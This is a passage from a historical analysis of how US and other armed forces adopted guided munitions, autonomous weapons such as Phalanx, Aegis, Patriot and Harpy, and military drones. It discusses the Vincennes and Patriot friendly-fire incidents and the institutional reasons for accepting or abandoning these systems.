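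Accurate bombs also depend on accurate information about the target. In May 1999 a B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with JDAMs and killed three people, because American intelligence officers had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. In April 2003 a B-1 bomber hit a site in Baghdad 47 minutes after an informant had placed Saddam Hussein there. The bombs landed where the crew intended, but Hussein survived, and American troops captured him eight months later.

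### The cruise missile's unwilling owners

A laser kit changed the bombs a bomber carried, but a cruise missile, a pilotless jet that flies into its target, might replace the bomber itself. American cruise missiles of the 1950s were huge and inaccurate. By 1970 engineers had a jet engine that weighed 68 pounds and had cut the weight of the guidance unit from about 300 pounds to 29. The missile corrected its course by comparing the height of the ground below it with a stored map.

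Navy and Air Force leaders were not eager for the new missile. The Navy's pilots, who had dominated the service since the Second World War, "saw little need for cruise missiles", according to *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* (Werrell, 1985). The Air Force wanted a new bomber, the B-1. But some civilian officials wanted the missile. After the first agreement to limit nuclear arms in 1972, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird sought money for a submarine-launched version, and Henry Kissinger wanted cruise missiles as something to bargain with. In 1973 the Pentagon ordered the two services to share their technology.

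President Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1 in June 1977. The defence secretary had calculated that existing B-52s armed with cruise missiles could do the same job, and that a B-1 force would cost about 40% more. The decision "shocked the top echelon of the Air Force", Werrell wrote, but it made the missile more important to the service, because ageing B-52s could no longer rely on getting past Soviet defences. The generals accepted the missile once they had lost the B-1. This fits Posen's theory that change comes from politicians, except that Carter acted to save money rather than out of fear of war.

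Self-interest explains only part of the Navy's reluctance. The US Navy did not field its Harpoon anti-ship missile until 1977, ten years after Soviet-made missiles sank an Israeli destroyer. Watts defends the delay on the grounds that American carrier aircraft could already sink missile boats long before the boats came within range. Officers on surface ships and submarines were keen on the Tomahawk cruise missile, which let them attack targets on land, a job that carrier pilots had long kept for themselves. The Navy had bought 4,201 Tomahawks by 1999. The Air Force, whose fighter pilots had no such need, converted fewer than 500 of its nuclear cruise missiles to carry ordinary explosives.

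A Tomahawk cost about $2 million, and early versions could take days to prepare because specialists had to map the route. American forces therefore used cruise missiles sparingly, and only against fixed targets. Tomahawks and the Air Force's cruise missiles made up about 3% of the guided weapons used in the four campaigns between 1991 and 2003. Presidents still valued them because they could order an attack without risking a pilot's capture. In August 1998 the United States fired 79 Tomahawks at targets in Sudan and Afghanistan, and that December it fired 415 cruise missiles of both kinds at Iraq.

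### Accuracy or control?

People chose the targets of nearly all these weapons, and guidance only made a hit more likely. The history only partly supports the conclusion that armed forces like predictable weapons and will therefore reject weapons that select their own targets.

The Air Force took nearly two decades to embrace laser-guided bombs because they lowered the value of a skill that pilots prized, which shows that predictable results do not guarantee rapid adoption. If officers had cared most about predictability, the Air Force would have embraced the bombs in 1973. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory also implies that they should have spread quickly, since they were a cheap addition to existing aircraft.

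It is also doubtful that officers had humans choose the targets because they had considered the alternative and disliked it. The weapons could not make that choice themselves, since a laser seeker can detect only a spot of light, and a Tomahawk in 1991 could match the ground below to a stored picture but could not tell a tank from a tractor. Forces did accept weapons that homed without human help against targets at sea and in the air, which stand out from their surroundings. Watts calls the Sidewinder "entirely autonomous" once it has left the aircraft, although the pilot must first point it at a target.

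Some signs point to a real preference for human control. Soviet theorists in the 1980s expected computers to connect sensors directly to weapons, but Watts notes that the Americans built similar networks and kept people in charge of decisions to attack. The Air Force also insisted on a data link that would let a person intervene in LOCAAS, a small experimental missile that searched for its own targets. By 2007 the Air Force seemed ready to abandon the project, which Watts blames on a cultural reluctance to trust software. But the missile's expected price had also risen from $33,000 to about $75,000, and the Air Force had not yet fought a war in which it had to use the missile or fail.

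Submariners gave up control over a homing torpedo's final path because they had no other way to hit a submerged submarine. Jamming might likewise force a drone unit to give up control if it cuts the link to the operator too early for the terminal guidance that Ukrainian forces use.

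## Weapons that already choose their own targets

Homing torpedoes were among the first weapons that found their own targets. In 1943 the German navy introduced the T5, which steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. Allied aircrews began dropping the Mark 24, which circled underwater until it picked up the noise of a submarine that had just dived. Neither torpedo could tell friendly propellers from enemy ones, so both sides limited where their torpedoes could home. The T5 ran straight for about 400 metres before its homing switched on, and German submariners had orders to dive deep and keep quiet after firing. The Mark 24 did not home close to the surface, where Allied ships might be. Even so, T5s may have sunk one or two of the submarines that fired them.

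Armed forces have therefore had about eighty years to decide how much choice to leave to a weapon. The fullest public survey of the results is *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In April 2017 it listed 381 military systems with some autonomous function, 175 of them armed. In 154 systems, software helped to find or attack targets. The software only advised a person in 50 of these and only gathered information in 24, and the researchers could not tell what role it had in 31. The other 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement, and most of these protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles.

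These figures are out of date, and they leave out torpedoes and most other guided munitions, which SIPRI did not try to count. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, reports that more countries have since become producers. The United States, Western Europe, South Korea and Israel used to lead, but companies in China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe have become more prominent.

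### Simple tests inside tight bounds

The American CAPTOR mine, in service from 1979, was a homing torpedo in a capsule anchored to the seabed. It detected submarines by sound, ignored surface ships, and released the torpedo when a submarine came within range. A CAPTOR could wait for months, but it stayed where the navy had put it, so friendly submarines could avoid it.

Phalanx, the radar-directed gun that protects many warships, selects a target in seconds. Its computer checks whether an object is approaching, will hit the ship, and is moving at a speed within limits that the crew can adjust. SIPRI notes that such guns seldom carry equipment for recognising friendly aircraft. They depend on few friendly objects flying fast and straight at a warship. In February 1991 the Phalanx on USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that the battleship Missouri had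 launched as a decoy, and a few rounds hit the Missouri. A land-based version fires only at incoming projectiles, while the ship's gun can also attack fast boats. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong thing.

Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, can defend a much larger area. Crews can set it to recommend targets or to attack them automatically, but they use the fully automatic mode only against anti-ship cruise missiles.

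Israel's Harpy, by contrast, searches for its targets. It flies to an area that its operators have chosen, listens for radar transmissions and dives onto the transmitter. Like a submarine's propellers, a working radar gives off a signal that a simple sensor can recognise. One later version can circle for nine hours. SIPRI found only four loitering weapons in service that could attack on their own, all of them Israeli. Three of the four also let a person control the attack, and operators seemed to use the autonomous mode against air defences and to prefer human control against vehicles. Azerbaijan used one of the four, the Harop, in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 and hit a bus full of Armenian volunteers, but a person reportedly controlled the attacks.

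### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried the Aegis combat system, which can engage targets automatically, but the crew chose this target themselves.

An earlier failure had made captains more willing to fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was in standby mode. New rules then stressed that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

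The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the next failure almost second by second from the data tapes of the Vincennes. The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, and climbed steadily along a recognised route towards Dubai. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats and had entered Iranian waters. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books fell off desks in the control room.

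Aegis tracked the airliner accurately, recording its rising altitude and civilian identification code, though it could not identify the type of aircraft. But an operator using a separate indicator briefly saw a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The signal may have come from another aircraft at the airfield, because the indicator followed the airliner only if the operator moved its range setting by hand. Another crewman then reported several times that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen should have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the screen in front of him.

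Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He held fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away because the ship had detected no fighter radar, then fired when it was about 10 miles away and had answered none of his warnings. Even then, the computer needed commands from the crew: one crewman pressed a button more than twenty times to request a guidance radar for the missiles, while the officer who had to authorise it kept pressing the wrong keys. On USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, the captain had already judged the aircraft to be no threat, and an observer recalled shouting in the control room about a commercial airliner.

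The investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Medical experts suggested that the crewman who reported a descent had become so sure of an attack that he misread evidence against it. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal in Rogers's decision to fire, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had been decisive.

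Both men considered the decision to fire reasonable, and the investigation found no negligence and assigned Iran part of the blame. The Pentagon was judging its own officers, so its verdict is less trustworthy than the tapes. Its first public account had also repeated the crew's mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe originally said the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor.

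The changes that followed left Aegis in place. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported plans to improve the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. Crist ordered a correction to guidance that labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Nobody faced discipline. A memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows that the Defense Secretary had one administrative censure withdrawn. Crowe wanted an Aegis cruiser to stay in the area because he considered it the best American defence against Iran's Silkworm missiles.

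A fully automatic Aegis might also have shot down the airliner, depending on its settings. It would have done so if it had been set to attack anything that flew towards the ship and ignored warnings.

### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and targets are much harder to identify. Hawley, a psychologist who has worked on Patriot for the US Army since the late 1970s, recalls that the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode.

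That restraint ended in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to manage each step. Crews reported some close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Army left the war with great faith in the system. The Army then gave operators less training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews.

During the invasion of Iraq, on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile. The crew trusted the classification, and the battery fired, as the rules allowed in self-defence, killing the two airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. British investigators eventually blamed the Tornado's faulty identification equipment, according to The National Interest's *Fact*, though one unofficial account blamed Patriot's misidentification. Both could be true, since a jet that fails to identify itself is easier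 to mistake for a missile.

Allied pilots became afraid of Patriot. The next day an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar, but nobody was hurt. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) counts this incident along with the two shootdowns.

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting launchers on standby, so they could take a second look before a battery fired. On 2 April this precaution contributed to another death. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a nonexistent ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so one fired as soon as its launcher was ready. As Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* explains, a Patriot missile flies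 to a calculated meeting point and uses its own radar for the final approach. This one found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

Patriot's errors were the reverse of those on the Vincennes. The machine misidentified one aircraft and reported a missile that did not exist, and the crews failed to correct it. In the second shootdown, the officer also seems to have forgotten, or never known, what the machine would do next. This case illustrates CNAS's warning that even systems with fixed rules can be too complex for their users to predict. American batteries fired at eleven targets in that war, two of which were friendly aircraft.

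An Army board criticised training built on "rote drills" and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unfair because the crews had done what the Army taught them. The Army's air-defence chief, Major General Michael Vane, asked for a broader review. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* quotes his concern about "unwarranted trust in automation". Vane described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

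Hawley had warned of such failures in an unpublished 1992 paper, which gives him some stake in this explanation but also shows that he did not invent it afterwards. He argues that a badly trained crew turns a supervised weapon into a fully automatic one, regardless of the rules. In his experience, officials have sometimes treated "a warm body" at the console as enough to meet the requirement for human control.

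After White's death the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission, so the rule nearly put Patriot out of action. It did no harm, because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still held this authority in 2017. The Army added checks and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it hardly lengthened crew training, and operators still made similar mistakes in later tests.

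### The searching weapons that forces dropped

The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which the US Navy fielded in the 1980s, could search for a ship over the horizon. It took roughly half an hour to fly its full range of about 250 nautical miles. By then, a warship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its last known position, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. The missile therefore flew a search pattern and attacked a ship that its sensors classified as the target. Merchant ships might be in the same area, and the crew that had launched the missile could not call it back.

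The US Navy withdrew the Tomahawk anti-ship missile in the early 1990s and converted missiles to attack targets on land. The risk of sinking a neutral ship was a good reason not to fire one, but the collapse of the Soviet Union had also removed the fleet it was built to sink. The Navy kept Harpoon, a shorter-range missile that also finds ships with its own radar, so it had not rejected anti-ship missiles that home in on their targets. As China's navy grew, it bought another long-range anti-ship missile, LRASM, which SIPRI lists among the few guided munitions with some ability to select targets. This sequence suggests that the Navy withdrew the Tomahawk version more because the Soviet fleet was gone than because it distrusted autonomy.

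LOCAAS, a small US Air Force missile that searched for vehicles with a laser scanner, never entered service. SIPRI says controversy over autonomous targeting was a key reason, alongside cost and technical problems, why LOCAAS and similar American, British and German projects were cancelled. SIPRI cites Watts for the Air Force's reluctance, so the two accounts are one piece of evidence.

The data link that the Air Force demanded should have saved LOCAAS if distrust had been the only problem, but the missile's price had also risen. NLOS-LS, a US Army project on SIPRI's list, ended in 2010 after its missile missed several test targets and became very expensive. Distrust probably made these weapons easier to cancel, but cost and the lack of an urgent target were at least as important. Israel kept the Harpy, having fought Syrian air defences in Lebanon in 1982 and expecting to fight them again.

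### What made autonomy acceptable

In these cases, forces appear to accept autonomy for defence, against machines, and in fights that last seconds, but rarely for open-ended searches. The table lets readers check each part of that pattern. It adds two weapons that SIPRI describes: the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun that detects people, and the Dual-Mode Brimstone, a British missile that can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles.

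| Weapon | Mainly defensive? | Target | Time spent waiting or searching | What forces did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedoes | No | Ships and submarines | Minutes | Adopted them widely |
| CAPTOR | Partly | Submarines | Months | Kept it for about two decades |
| Phalanx | Yes | Missiles, aircraft, boats | Seconds | Adopted it widely |
| Patriot, automatic mode | Yes | Missiles | Seconds to minutes | Kept it, with restrictions |
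| Super aEgis II | Yes | People | Seconds once a person appears | Required human approval |
| Harpy | No | Radars | Hours | Bought it in several countries |
| Dual-Mode Brimstone | No | Armoured vehicles | Minutes | Kept it, with optional laser control |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | No | Ships | Up to about half an hour | Withdrew it |
| LOCAAS | No | Vehicles | Up to about half an hour | Cancelled it |

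Whether a weapon is defensive or has to act quickly is a poor guide to whether it is allowed to choose its own targets. Torpedoes and the Harpy choose theirs although they are offensive, and so did the CAPTOR mine, although it waited for months. The sentry gun is defensive and quick, and its maker originally designed it to fire without a person, but customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company says all of them now require an operator to approve each shot. The gun can detect a human but cannot tell a soldier from a civilian.

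A better guide to where forces accept autonomy is whether a simple sensor can distinguish the target from everything else likely to be nearby. Few things sound like a submarine or fly at a ship like a missile, but a merchant ship can look like a warship on radar, and a lorry can look like a military vehicle. Patriot's automatic mode was suited to targets at the edge of space but failed in airspace full of friendly jets. Brimstone's radar can reportedly reject cars, buses and buildings, but its operators must still judge beforehand whether civilians or friendly troops are in the area. This rule is drawn from nine existing weapons, so it may fit future ones less well. It implies that better recognition software will widen the range of targets for which forces accept autonomy. In 2017, however, SIPRI found such software reliable only in good weather and against plain backgrounds.

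Failures did not lead forces to withdraw these weapons. Aegis and Patriot stayed in service after killing the wrong people, while forces gave up the Tomahawk anti-ship missile and LOCAAS without ever using them in combat. Forces kept the weapons they needed and changed the displays, training or authority to fire. The Air Force, whose own pilots Patriot had endangered, imposed the tightest restriction. The deaths of 290 civilians on a foreign airliner led to milder changes, but the causes also differed, because Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. The contrast fits the earlier argument that armed forces correct unreliable weapons fastest when their own people are at risk.

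Restrictions also weaken when a threat grows. For years, the US Army declined to field systems that let a vehicle shoot down incoming anti-tank missiles. These systems react in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each shot, and their explosive rounds can hit civilians or nearby troops. By 2017, anti-tank missiles had spread to armed groups, and American planners were worried about Russian forces. The Army was speeding up its purchases of the defensive systems, although the danger to bystanders remained.

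## Drones in the United States armed forces, 1960s to 2025

In December 1972 the US Air Force relied almost entirely on drones to photograph the damage its bombers were doing around Hanoi. By the spring of 1979 it had cancelled all its major drone projects and disbanded its drone group, and it did not form another drone squadron until 1995. This history is relevant to autonomous weapons because both technologies threaten to replace the crews of existing aircraft, and because the American armed forces have had sixty years to decide what to do with drones. Most of these drones had little autonomy, which they used for flying and navigating, and a person chose the target when one fired a weapon.

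Ehrhard (2010), in *Air Force UAVs*, describes the Air Force's drones up to 2000 in detail. The study comes from a doctoral dissertation that used declassified documents and interviews to compare drone programmes across the American services. For each programme, Ehrhard weighs outside influences, such as technology, the enemy and Congress, against influences within the service. He concludes that Air Force drones failed mainly because crewed aircraft, missiles and satellites did the same jobs better, and that a drone needs supporters at every level of a service, from the flight line to the chief of staff. He looked for pilots who had obstructed drones to protect their jobs and found no significant case. Ehrhard had spent 26 years in the Air Force, once worked for Andrew Marshall, and was advising the Air Force's chief of staff when the study came out, so his defence of the pilots needs checking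 against his own evidence.

In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), Schneider and Macdonald ask why some kinds of unmanned weapon became popular in the United States while others languished. They cover more than a century of mines, torpedoes, missiles, satellites and drones, using military writings, historical records and interviews with senior decision-makers. On their podcast, they say that people, beliefs and identities shaped the American arsenal, and they call it a myth that technology progresses independently of human choices. Coventry (2026), reviewing the book for a CIA journal, describes two beliefs that, according to the book, influence what the Pentagon buys. One is that military technology advances in sudden leaps and that whoever moves first gains an advantage. The other is that the public will not tolerate casualties, so the armed forces should take Americans off the battlefield.

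Ehrhard stresses performance, while Schneider and Macdonald stress beliefs. Both explanations can be right about the same drone, because beliefs affect which drones get development money and performance affects which of those survive.

### Reconnaissance over Vietnam

American interest in reconnaissance drones grew after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane in May 1960 and put its pilot on trial. The National Reconnaissance Office, a secret agency that managed spy satellites and aircraft, paid a company called Ryan to turn a jet-powered target drone into a camera aircraft. Ryan had it ready in 91 days, but finding a user was harder. The head of Tactical Air Command, which ran the fighters, "wanted no part of unmanned aircraft", according to an officer who briefed him. Several offices in Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, also refused the drone before the command's director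 of operations accepted it.

The drone, soon known as the Lightning Bug, began flying over China in August 1964. Its first seven missions produced only two reels of film. When China shot one down that November, the New York Times reported it on the front page, but it caused little controversy. As Schneider and Macdonald would expect, demand for the drone came from the wish to avoid losing people, although officials feared the political consequences of a pilot's capture more than a pilot's death.

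Over North Vietnam, drones did jobs that commanders would not have given to a crew. In February 1966 the Air Force sent one to be hit by a Soviet-made missile. Before the explosion it transmitted the missile's guidance and fuse signals, which engineers used to build jammers. Other drones flew programmed routes under the monsoon clouds to take photographs, with a navigation error of about 3% of the distance flown. After 200 miles a drone could be six miles off course, but at low altitude it had to pass within a mile of its target to get a useful picture. Before the ceasefire of 1973, the drones reached fewer than half of their assigned targets.

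Better navigation and years of practice had made drones dependable by late 1972. During the bombing of Hanoi that December, they flew 77 reconnaissance sorties, compared with 12 by crewed RF-4C jets. But drones flew only 12% of American reconnaissance sorties that year and about 3% over the whole war. Each mission took nearly 30 people, an aircraft to launch the drone, and a helicopter to catch it in mid-air as it came down by parachute. Ehrhard thinks drones improved reconnaissance more than they saved lives, because commanders would not have sent crewed aircraft to many of the places where drones flew.

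### Why the Air Force gave up its drones

The NRO had paid for most of the programme, but it withdrew in 1974 as satellites took over the drones' work. Tactical Air Command had meanwhile changed its mind about drones and spent years trying to take them from the bomber generals. It succeeded in 1976, but less than three years later the drone group no longer existed.

The Air Force had stayed interested in drones in between. In 1970 a symposium it held with RAND recommended them for almost every kind of mission, including air combat. Two successive chiefs of staff agreed, including General John Ryan, who had started as a sceptic. When his superior had ordered him to get to know the drones, he had flown to Florida, touched one and flown home. By 1972 the Air Force was running 14 of the Pentagon's 16 major drone programmes. This enthusiasm fits the belief in technological leaps that Schneider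 and Macdonald describe. It led supporters to promise savings that engineers could not deliver.

The most ambitious attempt to build on the Lightning Bug was a drone that could carry cameras, jammers or bombs in a European war. Skies there were often overcast, Soviet forces could jam the control link, and a helicopter waiting at 10,000 feet to catch a drone would have been an easy target. A unit able to fly 18 electronic-warfare sorties a day would have cost $35.3 million a year to run, while a wing of 72 F-4E fighters cost $25 million and could fly hundreds of sorties a day. The SALT II arms-control treaty would also have counted the drone as a nuclear cruise missile, because it could carry weapons more than 600 kilometres, even though it had no nuclear role.

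European air-traffic authorities also objected to a different, high-flying drone that would have had to climb through airliners' airspace. The Air Force bought more U-2s instead, and put money from cancelled drones into a crewed jamming aircraft. Its main answer to Soviet air defences was the F-117 stealth aircraft.

An officer with no attachment to cockpits could have made the same choices, which supports Ehrhard. The Air Force expected to lose pilots at a high rate in Europe and still preferred crewed aircraft. The wish to avoid casualties therefore helps explain why armed forces look for alternatives, but not why they choose a drone over a stealthy aircraft or a long-range missile. Comparing an immature technology with a mature one was also somewhat unfair to drones, and the cancellations slowed research that might have made them competitive.

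Some of Ehrhard's own evidence shows distrust of aircraft that flew themselves. In the 1980s the NRO, the CIA and the Air Force developed an enormous stealthy drone to track Soviet mobile missiles. Air Force officials reportedly insisted that the prototype carry a pilot and that the final version have room for an optional cockpit. They had a practical reason, since each aircraft might have cost more than $1 billion and carried secret equipment over enemy territory. Every agency added requirements until, as the programme's manager put it, the aircraft "had to do everything but milk the cow". The intelligence agencies cancelled it in December 1992.

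### Aquila

The US Army's best-known drone failure was Aquila, and pilots had little to do with it. In the mid-1970s the Army began work on Aquila as a small propeller-driven drone that would find targets for the artillery and mark them with a laser, so that shells such as Copperhead could home in on them. The Army then wanted it to see at night, resist jamming and survive Soviet anti-aircraft fire. All the equipment had to fit into an aircraft small enough to be hard to see.

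Congress's auditors reported in 1997 that the Army had first expected to spend $123 million developing the Aquila drone and $440 million buying 780 of them. By the time the Army abandoned the program in 1987, it had spent more than $1 billion, and buying 376 aircraft would have cost another $1.1 billion. In tests, Aquila met its requirements on only 7 of 105 flights.

Congress responded to Aquila and to other overlapping projects by freezing drone budgets and putting the services' programmes under a joint office. Congress meant to save money, but these measures also helped to end Amber, a drone that worked. Abraham Karem, an Israeli engineer, had designed Amber for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, with some support from the Navy and the CIA. In June 1988 it stayed in the air for nearly 40 hours. The Navy did not defend the project, and the joint office was more interested in short-range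 battlefield drones.

### The Predator

Karem put his earnings into a simpler version of Amber for export, the Gnat 750, and nearly went bankrupt before a larger company bought the designs. When American officials wanted to watch the war in Bosnia, the CIA could get the Gnat quickly because the company had already built aircraft and equipment for Turkey. The Pentagon then ordered a larger version, the Predator. Operators could control it by satellite from far beyond the horizon, and GPS solved the navigation problem that had troubled the Lightning Bug. The Predator first flew in July 1994 and was flying missions over Bosnia a year later.

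No service had asked for the Predator. The Air Force and the Navy both declined to run the Bosnian operation, so an Army-led unit did. Then General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, decided he wanted the drone and formed a squadron in August 1995, months before the Pentagon chose which service would own it. Fogleman told Ehrhard, "If the Army took Predator, they would just screw it up." He could also see that Congress liked the drone and that the Pentagon would field it anyway. Fogleman's decision strongly supports Sapolsky's view that services innovate when they fear losing a mission to a rival.

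The Air Force had taken on an unfinished prototype. Pentagon testers had found it unreliable and had not examined how well it could survive enemy fire. The squadron's first commander recalled having to build maintenance and training procedures from nothing.

Arming the Predator took from the spring of 1999 to October 2001 (Whittle, 2011). During the Kosovo war, Predator crews could see targets but struggled to describe them to pilots overhead, so the Air Force added a laser to mark the targets. General John Jumper then pushed to add missiles. Government lawyers first had to decide whether an armed Predator would break a treaty with Moscow that banned ground-launched cruise missiles. They concluded that it would not, because the drone was an aircraft designed to return and land.

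The CIA's search for Osama bin Laden made the project urgent. In the autumn of 2000 the agency flew unarmed Predators over Afghanistan to look for him, and one filmed a tall man in white who was probably bin Laden, but no weapon was close enough to use. In early September 2001 the CIA and the Air Force were still discussing who would pay for an armed version and who would order it to fire. The attacks of 11 September ended the discussion, and an armed Predator flew over Afghanistan on 7 October, the first night of the war.

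### Gates and the pilots

Robert Gates became defence secretary in December 2006. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted far more drone video than they were getting, and in a speech to Air Force officers in April 2008, Gates said that obtaining it had been "like pulling teeth". He also complained that in 1992, when he ran the CIA, the Air Force had refused to share the cost of a pilotless aircraft. The preface to Ehrhard's study offers a kinder explanation, that the Air Force had just spent years on the enormous stealth drone and was winding it down. That could explain a reluctance to start again, but pilots' preferences may also have played a part.

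Gates set up a task force that spring to get more surveillance aircraft to the wars. In June he dismissed the Air Force's civilian head and its chief of staff, officially over the careless handling of nuclear weapons. The Air Force kept about a dozen armed drone patrols in the air around the clock in 2007 and about 50 in 2011.

Posen's theory fits this episode well. Gates, a civilian leader alarmed by a war, overruled the Air Force, and in his speech he urged officers to learn from John Boyd, a fighter pilot famous for defying his superiors. But the Air Force was already expanding its drone force when Gates intervened, and it lacked enough trained crews as well as enthusiasm for drones.

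Ordering more drone patrols was easier than raising the status of the pilots who flew them. In a 2012 article in Armed Forces Journal, Lawrence Spinetta, an Air Force fighter pilot who had moved to drones, and Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, used promotion rates to measure that status. They argued that drone pilots were less likely to be promoted than their peers and that the Air Force was neglecting a field on which its future depended. In 2014, Congress's auditors found that drone pilots had done worse than average in 20 of 24 promotion rounds since 2006.

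The figures do not prove that promotion boards looked down on drones. Air Force officials told the auditors that commanders who had to give up pilots for drone duty had often sent less competitive ones. If so, the boards may have judged them fairly. But the commanders' choices are evidence that drone duty had low status, since they kept the pilots they valued most for crewed aircraft. Rosen's theory predicts that ambitious officers will avoid such a speciality. The Air Force made drone pilot a separate career around 2010, so a lieutenant who joined then could not expect to become a general before about 2030.

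Pilots' professional identity also seems to have affected how much the Air Force automated. The Air Force used trained pilots, who landed the Predator by hand, while the Army let enlisted soldiers operate the Gray Eagle, a close relative that took off and landed itself. The Air Force's requirement for pilots began with the Predator programme's manager, a naval officer who was not an aviator. The manager insisted on military pilots because the drone would share crowded foreign airspace with other aircraft. This was a sensible reason to require pilots, but a weaker reason to land by hand once software could land drones reliably.

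### The Navy's strike drone becomes a tanker

On 10 July 2013 an X-47B, an experimental uncrewed jet, landed itself on the aircraft carrier George H.W. Bush off the coast of Virginia. Computers on the ship and the aircraft exchanged precise satellite positions and guided the jet to the arresting wires, with people supervising but not steering. It landed twice that day. On a third approach it detected a fault in its navigation system and flew to an airfield on shore, as designed. In 2015 an X-47B became the first drone to refuel in flight without a pilot steering it.

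The X-47B had two bomb bays but never carried a weapon. It came out of a joint Navy and Air Force project, which the Air Force left in 2006 to pursue other aircraft. In 2008 Ehrhard and Robert Work, a defence analyst, argued that the Navy should follow the X-47B with a stealthy drone that could fly much farther than a crewed fighter, so that carriers could attack while staying out of reach of Chinese missiles.

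The Navy called the planned successor UCLASS, for "unmanned carrier-launched airborne surveillance and strike". From late 2012, officials rewrote its requirements in favour of a cheaper aircraft that would mainly watch areas with weak air defences and carry a light load of bombs. Several members of Congress objected that carriers needed a drone able to attack well-defended targets. The Pentagon repeatedly delayed the competition, and in its February 2016 budget it replaced UCLASS with a drone tanker, the MQ-25. In August 2018 Boeing won an $805 million contract for the first four aircraft. The MQ-25 is supposed to deliver about 15,000 pounds of fuel to other aircraft 500 nautical miles from the carrier. At the end of 2025 it had still not entered service.

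Horowitz sees this as a case of naval aviators protecting their own aircraft. They had a motive, because a stealthy strike drone would have competed for missions and money with the F-35C, the crewed stealth fighter the Navy was about to receive, while a tanker lets crewed fighters fly farther. But the aviators' interests are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ray Mabus, the Navy's civilian head, said in 2015 that the F-35C would almost certainly be the last crewed strike fighter the Navy bought, and Work, who had argued for the strike drone, was deputy defence secretary when the Pentagon chose the tanker.

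The tanker was cheaper and less technically risky than a stealthy strike drone. Combining stealth, long range and a heavy bomb load is expensive, and Congress had imposed limits on defence spending in 2011. Tests of the X-47B had shown that a drone could operate from a carrier, but not that it could find targets, survive air defences or keep working when an enemy jammed its links. A tanker mostly needs the abilities that the X-47B had demonstrated. Rhodes notes in a review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* that a system needs more than mature technology and good test results to win funding, and the X-47B's record supports this.

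Disagreement about the mission is the best explanation for why the choice took so long, since cost and risk do not explain the delay. Some officials wanted a bomber and others a surveillance aircraft, and each change of mission restarted the argument about how much stealth, fuel and payload to buy. Almost everyone could accept refuelling, because the Navy was using a fifth or more of its F/A-18 fighters' flights to refuel other aircraft. The aviators' interests probably mattered most by leaving the strike drone without a group of naval officers willing to give up something else for it.

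### Apaches and Shadows

The Army's attempt to pair helicopters with drones began well. In Iraq in 2006, an aviation brigade paired Apache attack helicopters with drones from Task Force ODIN. The brigade's commander, A.T. Ball, told Steckler that 80% of missions succeeded when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95% when they worked together. If so, pairing cut the failure rate by up to three-quarters. But these figures are a retired commander's account of his own unit, and he did not say how he defined or counted success. Task Force ODIN also kept changing its equipment and used whichever aircraft suited the mission.

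The permanent version, which the Army began trying in 2014, was much more rigid. The Army was retiring its old scout helicopters and put Shadow drones into Apache units to fill the gap. It chose the Shadow because soldiers already knew it and because an Apache pilot could take control of it from the cockpit. The drone would scout for the pilot and mark targets with a laser. An officer in the first squadron to deploy this way said the aim was to give Shadow operators "a gun pilot mentality".

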